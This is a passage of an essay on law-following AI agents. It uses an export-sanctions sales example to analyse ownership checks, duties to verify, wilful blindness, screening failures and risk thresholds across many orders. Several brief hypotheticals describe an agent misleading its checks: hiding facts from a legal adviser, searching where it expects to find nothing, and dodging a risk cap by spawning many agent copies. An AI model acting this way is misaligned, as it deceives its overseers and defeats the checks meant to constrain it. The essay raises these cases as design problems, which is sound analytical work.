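An ownership search can't settle a doubt about the law, such as how to treat a holding through a trust. In an early sketch of law-following AI, O'Keefe proposed that an agent needn't store all the law it has to follow. Instead, it would need to recognise when it was seriously uncertain about the law and then consult a legal expert system, the "Counselor". The Counselor could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expected it to be at least partly automated in the long run. It could even be a process inside the agent.

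The Counselor would estimate how likely the act was to be found illegal in an idealised dispute where everyone knew all the relevant facts. This keeps the agent from profiting from hidden evidence or better lawyers, but it also means the Counselor can't settle the pump case. It could only repeat the rule the agent already had, that shipping is illegal if blocked persons own at least half of the buyer and legal if they don't.

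O'Keefe also saw that an agent seeking approval might withhold facts that would lead the Counselor to say no, as a client might with a lawyer. Getting the agent to report what it knows is an unsolved technical problem. A factual check has a similar weakness, since an agent that wants to ship can search where it expects to find nothing.

The two kinds of advice are sometimes hard to separate. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, distinguishes legal uncertainty from factual uncertainty and adds a third kind, uncertainty about how the law applies to the facts. The agent may know the 50 Percent Rule and have the trust deed, and still not know whether this trust gives a blocked person an ownership interest. A lawyer can answer that only after reading the deed, so the agent has to gather the facts first. Muchmore argues that factual uncertainty and uncertainty about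 application are pervasive in daily life, which makes purely legal uncertainty seem less of a problem than people usually suppose.

The agent can compare the two kinds of advice with the same arithmetic. The unfamiliar export statute has a 30 percent chance of being strict and otherwise requires knowledge. For a buyer with p = 10 percent, the probability of a violation is 3 percent, which is above the threshold, so without advice the agent refuses. A lawyer who could say for certain which reading was right would let it ship in 70 percent of cases, which is worth $2,800. Knowing for certain who owns the buyer would let it ship in 90 percent of cases, which is worth $3,600.

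If the lawyer says the offence is strict, the agent still faces a 10 percent risk and has to check the ownership anyway. If the lawyer says it requires knowledge, the agent can ship without committing the offence, but one in ten such buyers is still blocked. But a legal answer can be reused, while an ownership search covers only one buyer. A $2,000 opinion on trusts, spread over 500 similar orders, costs $4 per order.

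### When liability leads people to look

An agent can use the three zones to find the best choice on its own figures. Economists have also asked whether liability gives people a reason to gather as much information as would be best for everyone, and the main result favours strict liability.

The reasoning starts from an example in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), in which an accident would cause a loss of 100. The chance of an accident is 15 percent with no care, 10 percent with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8 percent with high care, which costs 6. Adding the cost of care to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best for society. A strictly liable injurer pays for the care and for every accident, so the injurer has the same expected costs and also chooses moderate care.

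Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, extended this to people who don't know how dangerous their activity is. As Goeschl and Pfrommer (2015) describe the set-up in *Learning by Negligence*, a potential injurer can pay a fixed cost, for instance for more laboratory tests, to find out whether an activity is risky, and then decides how much care to take. Strict liability leads the injurer to gather information when it is worth its cost and to take the right amount of care afterwards. Because the injurer pays for the test and for any harm it could have prevented, the choice that minimizes the injurer's costs also minimizes society's.

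Liability for negligence can also work, but only if courts define negligence in the right way. They can hold people liable for either learning too little or taking too little care, or they can set the required care at the level that would be right for someone who had gathered the right amount of information. A standard based on what the injurer actually knew fails because the injurer can lower it by staying ignorant. A standard based on the true danger, whether or not anyone could reasonably have discovered it, also gives the wrong incentives.

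An offence that requires knowledge creates an extreme form of the first of these problems. Suppose the manufacturer cares only about avoiding violations. It can ship without looking into the buyer's ownership and keep $4,000, but if it looks and finds a blocked owner, it has to refuse. Looking can only cost it money, unless its suspicions were already strong enough for a court to treat avoiding the truth as knowledge. Under strict liability, ignorance doesn't protect the manufacturer, so it has a reason to look. This seems the best argument for making sanctions liability strict.

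Kaplow's 1990 article, *Optimal Deterrence, Uninformed Individuals, and Acquiring Information about Whether Acts Are Subject to Sanctions*, concerns people who don't know whether the law penalises what they plan to do. As Kaplow summarises this line of work in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), people who would gain little from the act abstain without checking, and people who would gain a great deal act without checking. Those in between pay to find out and then proceed if the sanction is low.

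This is the same division into three, but sorted by benefit instead of risk. We can reproduce it for the pumps by fixing p at 5 percent and L at $196,000 and letting the profit vary. The agent should refuse orders that would earn less than about $1,100, check those worth between $1,100 and about $185,000, and ship unchecked above that. Uncomfortably, on these figures a big enough order justifies skipping the check, because a false flag would cost too much.

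Kaplow finds that private and social incentives to gather information match in the simplest case, where liability is strict and courts make no predictable errors. They can differ if there is legal error, if people misjudge the value of information, if they can use it to get round the law, or if the rule is negligence. In the 1990 article, Kaplow also asked whether people who break the law by mistake should face lower sanctions than those who knew better, and found no general reason for leniency on grounds of deterrence. Leniency may still be right when the sanction itself burdens society, as prison does, because mistaken people comply less often and so incur the sanction more often.

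### Whether the assumptions hold for an AI agent

These results assume that whoever decides whether to check also bears the whole loss. In sanctions law the manufacturer instead bears a penalty set by a schedule, which may differ greatly from the harm. This matters less for checking than for shipping without a check. On the manufacturer's own figures, the zone for checking runs from 0.14 to 16 percent. If we add the earlier invented figures for public harm ($200,000) and a wrongly refused buyer's loss ($6,000), it runs from about 0.15 to 19 percent. An agent that counts only the manufacturer's losses would therefore treat only a few buyers, those near the edges of the zone, differently from one that counts everyone's.

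They disagree much more if the manufacturer expects to escape liability. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, notes that liability gives weaker incentives when injurers may avoid a lawsuit or may be unable to pay in full. Suppose the agent thinks OFAC would catch only 5 percent of violations and cuts L to $9,800. It then ships without checking at any risk up to 2.8 percent, about twenty times the original limit. Using the full penalty restores the incentives to check and to refuse.

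Insurance can also weaken the incentive to check. Shavell's 1992 model and related work by Kaplow and Shavell assume that injurers are indifferent to risk and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle drop both assumptions. They find that under liability rules, people who dislike risk still have reason to inform themselves if they can't insure. If they can insure, they may prefer not to know, because customers who learn they are a high risk pay higher premiums, while uninformed customers can insure against both the accident and the possibility of being a high risk. An AI supplier that promised to cover its customers' penalties could similarly reduce a manufacturer's incentive to pay for checks.

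Information can also be useful for the wrong purpose. An agent that learns that blocked persons own exactly half of the buyer could suggest that one of them transfer a small stake to a relative and then place the order again. The check would be valuable to the manufacturer without helping the people the sanctions protect. In a recent article in the *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization*, Lee finds two further distortions when sellers are strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about. Sellers may test too much in secret, so that they can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. The agent's log can discourage checks in much the same way. A manager who intends to ship anyway would rather the log contained no flag, because a flag can turn an honest violation into a reckless one.

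Goeschl and Pfrommer question a different assumption, that people can learn about a risk without taking it. Some dangers of a new technology appear only once many people use it, and everyone then learns from the early users' experience. Strict liability may discourage those users, and Goeschl and Pfrommer show that a well-designed negligence rule can sometimes do better. An agent can investigate who owns a buyer without selling it anything, so that problem doesn't arise here. But their point about learning from others still applies. An exporter that discovers a hidden owner learns something useful to other exporters but gets no reward for helping them, so even a strictly liable firm may search too little.

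Cheap checks help with only part of this. An AI agent may be able to read a register and trace the shareholders for a few cents, which gives people less reason to skip the check to save the fee. Cheap reading should also help with complicated law. Kaplow, in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Rules*, finds that some people don't learn complex rules because of the cost of working out how the rules apply to them, and an agent lowers that cost.

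But most of the cost of checking a lawful buyer comes from false flags, which lose an average of $200 in lawful profit per check. Cutting the fee from $50 to nothing therefore moves the lower limit of the checking zone only from 0.14 to 0.11 percent. Halving the rate of false flags would save $100, twice as much as making the check free. A free check also makes little difference to an agent that discounts the penalty to $9,800, because it would still ship unchecked at risks up to 2.2 percent. For agents that can check for almost nothing, the accuracy of the check and the size of L matter more than the fee. Whether agents actually check when they should is an empirical question, and some laws require a check even where this arithmetic favors skipping it.

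## Legal duties to verify

An agent that uses the three zones checks a buyer only when the answer might change what it does. But some rules require a check whatever the seller expects to find, and some regulators lower the penalty for a company that checked, even if it learned nothing.

### Three reasons to check

If a buyer has a 5 percent chance of being blocked, the $50 ownership search is worth its cost, so the agent would run it even if no law required it. OFAC urges companies to screen their customers, but it generally penalises them for selling to a blocked buyer, not for failing to search.

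Suppose the law requires a seller who knows of a restricted shareholder to find out how much of the buyer that shareholder owns. A buyer's annual report names a restricted company among its minor shareholders but gives no figure, and the agent puts the chance of a prohibited sale at 0.1 percent. A flag from the $50 search would raise that estimate to only about 1.8 percent, below the 2 percent threshold, so by its own estimates the agent would ship regardless of the result. The law still requires the search, even though it could not change the agent's decision.

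A company may also pay for a check only to reduce its penalty. Suppose it can pay $30 for a dated certificate that the buyer's name isn't on OFAC's list. The agent already has this information, and the certificate doesn't cover hidden owners, so it wouldn't prevent any unlawful sales. But if OFAC would take $25,000 off the penalty of a company that kept such certificates, the buyer is 1 percent likely to be blocked, and OFAC catches every violation, the certificate reduces the expected penalty by $250.

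Reducing the penalty for good compliance can make unlawful sales more common. Taking $25,000 off a loss of $196,000 raises the agent's risk threshold for shipping from 2 percent to about 2.3 percent, so it would ship to slightly riskier buyers without learning anything more about them. To avoid this, the agent should set the loss, L, at the full penalty before any such reduction.

These reductions can be large but are hard to predict. Mondaq's *OFAC settles violations of sanctions involving prohibited securities trading* reports that TradeStation Securities, an online broker, paid half of its $2,221,322 base penalty. The law firm Willkie (2026) attributes the amount partly to repairs TradeStation made after discovering the problem. Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026) reports that IMG Academy, a Florida school and sports-training centre, got no reduction on its $1,720,000 base penalty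 because OFAC decided that the aggravating and mitigating factors cancelled out. In some countries, the same check can remove liability instead of only lowering the penalty, because due diligence is a complete defence to certain strict-liability offences. In Canada, this applies to most regulatory offences.

### When a required check seems worthless

For the buyer at 0.1 percent, an agent that considered only its expected return would skip the search and save $73 on average. But the duty makes it unlawful to ship without searching, so a law-following agent must choose between searching, which is worth $3,727, and refusing, which is worth nothing. Where the duty applies, the agent therefore checks every buyer below about 16 percent, including those it would otherwise have shipped to unchecked, and refuses the rest.

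The agent should turn the order down if finding the percentage would cost more than about $3,780. Refusing also satisfies the duty, which applies only to sellers who go ahead with the sale.

The belief-based rule works well here, even though liability for the sale is strict. The agent knows whether it has run the search, even if it can't be sure who owns the buyer. If it understands the duty, it will believe that shipping without a search is illegal and will refuse.

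Requiring a search can make sense even when it costs $73 and the agent puts the chance that the buyer is lawful at 99.9 percent. A regulator can more easily check whether the seller looked up the shareholding than whether the agent's estimate came from good evidence or wishful thinking. Lawmakers may also care about losses that the seller's figures leave out. If the searches prove wasteful over thousands of orders, the manufacturer can show the regulator its records and ask for a narrower rule.

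### The export rule on affiliates

US export controls provide a detailed example of a duty to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them separately from OFAC's sanctions. Its Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and sellers need a licence to send them some or all US goods. Before September 2025, these restrictions did not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company. BIS's Affiliates rule (Federal Register, 2025) then extended them to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50 percent or more, counting combined and indirect stakes as OFAC does.

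BIS also publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that should make an exporter suspicious, and the Affiliates rule added number 29. Suppose the pump agent reads in a trade magazine that a listed company has bought shares in the buyer. Under Red Flag 29 the manufacturer would go through these steps:

1. The duty begins when the seller has "knowledge" that a company on the Entity List, or on BIS's list of military end-users, owns part of the buyer. A stake of any size is enough. Knowing about an owner that is restricted only because of its own shareholders also counts.
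2. The seller must determine what percentage of the buyer these owners hold.
3. If they hold less than 50 percent in total, the Affiliates rule doesn't require a licence, though BIS advises caution about significant minority owners. If they hold 50 percent or more, the buyer is under the same restrictions as its owners. Where the owners' restrictions differ, the strictest apply.
4. If the seller can't determine the percentage, it must get whatever licence a sale to the listed owner would need, unless an exception applies. Without one, it must stop.

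"Knowledge" here includes reason to know as well as actual knowledge, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"*. If a page in an agent's own file named a listed shareholder and the agent overlooked it, the agent would probably have had reason to know, so the duty would still apply.

Liability for the export itself is strict, although BIS considers knowledge when it sets the penalty. Even when ignorance prevents the Red Flag 29 duty from arising, it doesn't make the shipment lawful.

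The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is less clear about what a seller must do when nothing looks suspicious. Under its *Know your customer guidance*, exporters have no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or an express requirement elsewhere in the regulations. But in its explanation of the Affiliates rule, BIS wrote that exporters have "an affirmative responsibility to know the ownership" of the foreign companies they deal with. The difference may not matter much for a cautious agent, because strict liability already gives it a reason to check.

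Once the seller knows about a listed owner, it can break the rule without shipping to a prohibited buyer. Suppose the agent can't find the owner's percentage stake, ships without the licence that a shipment to the listed owner would require, and later learns that the stake was only 20 percent. The shipment still appears to have been a violation, because BIS's wording required the seller to resolve the red flag or get a licence before proceeding, and the seller did neither. Even if the agent had put the chance of majority ownership at 0.1 percent, the chance that its shipment broke the rule was close to 100 percent.

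Applying for a licence can also serve as a check, because BIS may have better information about the buyer's ownership than the manufacturer does. The manufacturer has to explain how it investigated the ownership and why it couldn't work out the percentage. If BIS can establish that listed companies own less than half of the buyer, it returns the application and notes that the manufacturer needs no licence.

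### A suspended duty and a current one

Exporters don't currently have to follow the Affiliates rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year in November 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but export controls remained in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). BIS had announced no further change by early December.

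The suspension doesn't affect OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, so the pump manufacturer still has to worry about blocked owners. But the suspension does mean the agent needs a current source of law. An agent with Red Flag 29 permanently in its instructions might hold up lawful orders in December, while one whose developer had deleted it might skip a required check if the rule returns in January.

A narrower duty has been in force since 19 November under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether persons in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China directly or indirectly own or control them. One of the new licence requirements applies when an exporter has "knowledge" that its chips will go to a data centre supplying large amounts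 of computing power to companies based in those places. Without the duty to investigate, an exporter could avoid that requirement by not asking.

### Wilful blindness

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts treat someone who deliberately avoids the truth as if they knew it. The US Supreme Court set out the test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to look for patents that its product might infringe, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent. American companies sold the copied fryers, and SEB sued the subsidiary for inducing them to infringe.

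That claim required knowledge of the infringement. The Court held that wilful blindness was enough, provided the defendant believes a fact is highly likely to exist and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The subsidiary met both conditions. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test of deliberate indifference to a known risk because it wanted wilful blindness to require more than recklessness or negligence.

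The doctrine therefore does not cover many cases of ignorance. Suppose the manufacturer receives 100 orders, each with a 10 percent chance of coming from a blocked buyer, and could identify every blocked buyer by searching.

| | The agent searches | The agent doesn't search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked buyers supplied | 0 | About 10 |
| Violations if the law requires knowledge | 0 | 0 |
| Violations if liability is strict | 0 | About 10 |

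Ten percent is hardly a "high probability", so an agent that deliberately avoided the search would probably not be wilfully blind. About ten blocked companies get pumps without anyone committing the knowledge offence. A duty like Red Flag 29 partly addresses this, because a seller who learns of even a small listed shareholder has to look further, long before majority ownership becomes highly probable.

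Under strict liability, a manufacturer can make its position worse by avoiding information about how its goods will be used. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells exporters "Do not self-blind", and gives the example of a company that has its sales staff discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods. That policy wouldn't protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor.

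For an AI agent, the equivalent might be an instruction not to open ownership documents, or a filter that removes them before the agent sees them. The *Global-Tech* test is hard to apply here. A developer who installs the filter before any orders arrive deliberately avoids information but has no belief about any particular buyer, so the first part of the test may not be met. BIS's guidance fits better because it covers a general policy of avoiding bad news.

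Sellers also get into trouble by disregarding warnings they have already received. In a settlement that the ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes, Adani Enterprises agreed to pay $275 million over 32 apparent violations involving purchases of Iranian gas "despite red flags". (OFAC calls violations "apparent" when it settles a case without formally finding that the company broke the law.)

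### When automated screening fails

A company can also miss a violation when its systems search as instructed. In 2019 Apple paid OFAC $466,912 over 47 apparent violations involving a Slovenian app developer on the sanctions list. The list gave the developer's name as "SIS d.o.o.", but Apple's records had "SIS DOO". Apple's screening software didn't match the two names, though an ordinary clerk probably would have.

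Three safeguards at the broker TradeStation failed at about the same time. According to Willkie, TradeStation used two tiers of software to block customers in sanctioned places by checking their internet addresses. An employee had turned off the first tier and forgotten to turn it back on. Another program that TradeStation used made the second tier read the address of a US-based server instead of the customer's. An automated tool for testing the controls also failed, according to Mondaq. TradeStation served people in Iran, Syria and Crimea between June 2021 and June 2022, and agreed to pay $1,110,661 for 481 apparent violations, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026).

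According to Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), the bank automated the routing of cross-border payments in 2021, using a vendor's directory to choose the banks that each payment would pass through. In March 2022 it learned that the directory included banks that OFAC had blocked. Payments involving blocked banks were one of four problems behind 475 apparent violations, with transactions worth about $14.8 million. The settlement covers all four problems, so we can't tell from it how much the directory alone cost the bank.

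These cases can't be used to estimate how often screening fails, because a successful screen produces no settlement. They do show that a clear result can mislead when the check is broken. TradeStation's second tier could not have identified a customer in Iran while it was reading a US server's address. A clear result from such a check should not change p, but an agent that doesn't know about the fault will lower p anyway, as it would after reading a forged register.

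### Paperwork and knowledge

A common objection to duties to verify is that they create paperwork without establishing the facts. The US-China Business Council (2025), which represents about 270 American companies doing business in China, made a version of this argument to BIS, writing that exporters often can't obtain reliable ownership data, so Red Flag 29 forces them to apply for a licence or halt the sale. In its survey, 62 percent of member companies named due diligence as a main difficulty in complying with export controls. It also said that suppliers of scanners and laboratory reagents had to assume the worst about Chinese civilian hospitals with unclear ties to the military and stop shipping to them.

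The Council's members want to sell to China, and it doesn't say in its comment how many searches fail. But BIS acknowledges that some countries have opaque ownership structures and little accurate data. The experience of Pegasus Worldwide Logistics, a Californian freight forwarder with about a dozen employees, also lends the objection some support. Pegasus had told its staff to compare the parties to each transaction with OFAC's list. It still arranged to ship a machine from a sanctioned Chinese supplier without recognising who the supplier was, and paid $175,015 to settle with OFAC, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Pegasus Worldwide Logistics Settles with OFAC for $175,015* (2026).

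Still, a duty can be useful even when the seller's search finds nothing. Under Red Flag 29, a seller who can't determine the percentage has to stop or bring the case to BIS, so a failed search doesn't count as permission. But sellers will also refuse some lawful buyers. BIS expected only 245 extra licence applications a year, while the Council cites an estimate that the rule directly covers more than 20,000 Chinese entities. If both figures are about right, many sellers would presumably drop a doubtful buyer without asking BIS.

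The Council's proposed remedy could make the paperwork problem worse. It wants BIS to hold exporters liable only if they had knowledge, and to protect those who do "commercially reasonable" research. For less sensitive goods, an exporter would collect documents including official register extracts, a report from a reputable data provider and a signed statement from the buyer that restricted companies don't own half of it. The exporter could then rely on the verified ownership for a year unless contrary information appeared. An agent would have a clear point at which to stop searching and would refuse fewer lawful buyers. But a buyer hiding restricted owners would sign the statement too, and the documents would protect the seller whether or not they had reduced the chance of a prohibited sale.

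Good records also don't help someone who misreads the rule. In an example from the Council's comment, listed companies A and B own 30 percent and 25 percent of a buyer, and another listed company owns half of B. The Council multiplies B's 25 percent by one half, adds A's share and gets 42.5 percent, which would leave the buyer unrestricted. Under the rule as BIS published it, B's stake counts in full, so the total is 55 percent and the buyer is restricted.

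The objection that duties to verify produce paperwork rather than effective checks may be stronger for AI agents, because an agent can write a convincing account of a search in seconds. A long file is weak evidence that the agent looked in the right place or would have recognised a blocked owner. Compliance staff could learn more by mixing test orders from invented companies, whose owners they know, in with real orders and counting how many blocked owners the agent catches. At TradeStation, one test login through an Iranian internet address would probably have exposed the fault.

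## Small risks repeated over many acts

An agent can stay below its risk threshold on every order and still break the law dozens of times a year. Suppose the sales agent handles thousands of orders a year. Every buyer has passed the best ownership search available, but each sale still has a 0.5 percent chance of being prohibited. The agent's threshold is 2 percent, so it ships every order.

If each order has a chance p of being a violation, and one buyer being blocked doesn't change the chance that another is, the chance of at least one violation in n orders is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

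| Orders at p = 0.5% | Chance of at least one violation | Expected violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.025 |
| 200 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

On the earlier figures for gains and losses, the 10,000 orders bring in $39.8 million and lose $9.8 million. The agent made the right decision on each order by its own arithmetic. But the manufacturer can predict in January that it will supply about fifty blocked companies by December, and under strict liability each of those sales is a violation.

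### The two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the same difficulty against moral theories that forbid some kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, whatever the consequences. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting. The theory tells you to shoot a skier who means to kill but absolutely forbids shooting one who is oblivious, and you can't be sure which kind either skier is.

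Suppose each skier has a 3 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The prohibition can't apply at every probability above zero, because almost any act has some chance of killing an innocent person. It can't apply only at certainty either, because then it would almost never apply.
2. It must therefore apply above some limit in between, say 5 percent.
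3. Shooting either skier carries a 3 percent risk, so you may shoot each one.
4. Shooting both carries a 5.9 percent risk of killing at least one innocent person, so you may not shoot both.
5. If it is right to do one thing whether or not you do another, and right to do the other whether or not you do the first, it is right to do both.

The last premise contradicts the two before it, and the same contradiction arises for any limit between zero and one. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls that premise "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". It applies only when each act is right whether or not you do the other. If cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both detonates it, the premise doesn't apply, because cutting the red wire is wrong if you also cut the blue one.

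Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman who can kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be strange to forbid that shot but allow him to kill them with two, which is a reason not to judge each shot separately. For the pumps, the equivalent is putting five buyers' orders in one container. Each order has a 0.5 percent risk of being an unlawful sale, but the container has about a 2.5 percent risk of including at least one.

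In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves more generally that any fixed limit on an act's own riskiness, whether based on the probability, average or spread of outcomes, will allow some acts individually but forbid them together. A rule that compares the act with its alternatives may avoid this problem.

### Individual rights, knowledge and separate choices

In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) defend the limit by applying it to each person's risk separately. They argue that this works when a prohibition rests on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each skier has a 3 percent chance of being wrongly killed, which is below the limit, and no individual faces the combined risk of 5.9 percent.

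This doesn't fit sanctions law, which exists to protect people other than the buyer. Every unlawful shipment may harm the same people, so the risks to them accumulate. It fits food and drug law better, because each customer takes only their own medicine. Even there, a company that ships 10,000 packages, each with a 0.5 percent chance of being adulterated, will commit about fifty offences, and the small risk to each customer is no defence.

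The reply also has trouble when risks fall repeatedly on one person. A customer who gets a refill every month passes a 2 percent limit with the fifth package. Huemer adds a harsher objection, in which the limit is 10 percent and a soldier can end a just war in either of two ways. One is to shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The other is to have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a missile, with a million innocent people inside. The individual limit forbids the shot but allows the missile, because no resident's risk exceeds 10 percent. Similarly, a drug company that knew exactly one of its 100 packages was adulterated could send out all of them, because each customer's risk would be only 1 percent, even though the company would be certain to break the law.

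Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, considers a rule based on knowledge instead of probability. As Tarsney describes it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a person may take a morally risky option only if they know that it is not of the forbidden kind. According to Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, Isaacs does not endorse the rule in the end. The rule is much stricter than the belief-based one, since it requires an agent that sees a 40 percent chance of a prohibited sale to refuse, because the agent doesn't know that the sale is lawful.

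An agent that shipped only when it knew a sale was lawful would never violate a strict liability law, since nobody can know something false. But the agent can't tell when it knows, because the fifty blocked buyers have the same clean files as the other 9,950. If a clean file is enough for knowledge whenever the buyer is lawful, the agent will think it knows in all 10,000 cases, and the manufacturer will be liable for the fifty sales to blocked buyers. If a 0.5 percent doubt is enough to rule out knowledge, the agent must refuse everyone.

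Tarsney judges each choice separately and sets no risk limit for a series of choices. One bullet that kills both skiers still counts as two choices, provided the shooter could have killed either skier alone. An agent that approves 10,000 orders with one command has likewise made 10,000 choices. Strict liability also treats each prohibited sale as a separate violation. But Tarsney accepts the awkward consequence that if the shooter can only kill both skiers or neither, there is one choice, and its 5.9 percent risk is over the limit. By the same reasoning, if the container had to sail with all five orders or none, the agent would have to leave it on the dock, even though the agent would have shipped each order alone. And the manufacturer still has no way to decide whether fifty violations a year is too many.

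### Putting a price on each risk

Huemer's solution is to drop absolute prohibitions. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with some finite weight W, then a probability p of that violation counts against it with weight p × W.

The threshold formula already works this way. An order with a 0.5 percent risk is worth $3,000 on average, so five are worth $15,000, whether they ship together or separately. The 2 percent threshold came from comparing one $4,000 gain with one $196,000 loss. The container can earn $20,000, so the agent can accept its 2.5 percent risk. The paradox returns only if someone treats 2 percent as a fixed limit on any act, however many sales it includes.

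Compliance staff who set fixed risk thresholds for classes of law should state that the thresholds apply to each sale. The suggested rule that an agent should always refuse above a 50 percent risk, however large the benefit, should also apply to each sale. If each of 200 orders is 99.5 percent likely to be lawful, a single approval covering all of them has a 63 percent chance of including a violation, and it would be absurd to block the whole batch for that reason.

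If risks are weighed against benefits, a large enough benefit can justify any risk, which absolutists will see as a problem. One way to limit this is to cap the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which saving lives never counts for more than 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. Saving lives then can't justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but it may justify one with up to about a 10 percent chance of doing so. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, find a similar approach promising for comparing minor ailments with a risk to someone's life.

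If the sales agent counted at most $20,000 of benefit from each order, its threshold would never rise above 9.3 percent, even for a sale worth millions. The ceiling has to apply to each order. If it applied to the year's total, the agent would count almost no benefit from later orders once the total neared the ceiling, and it would refuse them however small the risk.

### A cap on the total risk

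The manufacturer might prefer to limit the chance that anything goes wrong at all. This limit is called a chance constraint in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best option within given limits. For example, a dam operator might sell as much electricity as possible while keeping the chance of flooding the valley to no more than 1 percent a year. The operator needs to estimate the probability of a flood but doesn't need to put a price on one.

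For the pumps, the problem might be:

maximise expected profit

subject to: probability of at least one violation ≤ 10%

If the orders are independent, the constraint holds as long as (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) is at least 0.90. If each order carries a 0.5 percent risk, the total risk is 9.99 percent for 21 orders and 10.4 percent for 22. The agent therefore ships 21 orders and refuses the twenty-second, although the price, the evidence and the risk are the same as for the first.

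This is a defect if the cap is meant to show which sales are justified. Tarsney makes the point about people, finding it implausible that one person may take a risk while another is forbidden to, merely because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget". The 22nd order adds slightly less to the chance of a violation than the first did (0.45 percentage points against 0.5). Refusing it makes economic sense only if a violation costs at least $796,000, about four times the assumed loss. If the cap is annual, the agent can sell the same buyer the pumps on 1 January, when the count resets.

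But later orders are sometimes more dangerous. Suppose the manufacturer can survive two penalties but a third would bankrupt it. Because a third violation requires two earlier ones, the 201st order is about forty times as likely as the 21st to cause the bankruptcy. An agent that doesn't yet know which past sales were unlawful therefore has a reason to become more cautious as orders accumulate. Even then, when the agent reaches the cap, it may be better to call in a person or buy a better search.

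Caps on total risk also work badly when there are many acts. Huemer imagines courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted limit. Over millions of trials, these courts will almost certainly still convict someone innocent, so such a cap would rule out nearly any criminal justice system. To keep 10,000 pump orders under a 10 percent cap, the agent would need to get each buyer's risk below about one in 95,000, but the search leaves it at one in 200.

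A cap on accumulated risk also has to specify whose risks count. Huemer observes that if jurors had to count only their own past risks, a juror who had already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need stronger evidence in the next trial than a new juror would. If they had to count everyone's, a stranger's earlier verdict could bar them from convicting. If the cap applied separately to each copy of an AI agent, a manufacturer could evade it by starting a new copy after every 21 orders. It would need 477 copies for 10,000 orders, each copy would stay under the cap, and the expected number of violations would still be fifty. To prevent this, the cap has to cover at least the whole company.

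Finally, a cap may leave no permitted option. In one of Lee-Stronach's cases, a doctor must treat thirty patients. Each has a 90 percent chance of responding to drug A and otherwise needs drug B, and the wrong drug does harm. There is only a 4 percent chance that drug A suits all thirty, so giving it to everyone breaks a 95 percent limit on the risk of harming someone. Giving everyone drug B is worse, and a mixture gives some patients a drug that is probably wrong for them. Giving everyone drug A is plainly the sensible choice. A sales agent could face the same problem when refusing an order might also be illegal, so a developer who uses a cap should have the agent fall back on the option with the lowest expected harm.

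### One policy for similar orders

The manufacturer could instead choose a rule in advance for all orders of the same kind, much as Anthropic's constitution has Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message. The manufacturer would compare the results of policies, such as "ship after a clear search", over a year. The first and last orders would get the same treatment, and someone would have to decide whether to accept fifty violations.

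If gains and losses simply add up, this gives the same answer as pricing each order. It does better when an improvement has a large fixed cost. Suppose a $2 million ownership database would catch half of the fifty blocked buyers. It would save $4.9 million over the year, but an agent that considers one order at a time would never suggest buying it, because the average saving per order is only $490.

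It is harder to say when a policy that is known to harm some people is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's answer that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Lee-Stronach objects that Hansson doesn't explain what makes a risk "part of" such a system. The test also fits export trade poorly, because people harmed by a blocked company may gain nothing from the manufacturer's lawful sales. Counting their losses in L, as the earlier figures included harm to the public, is probably their best protection.

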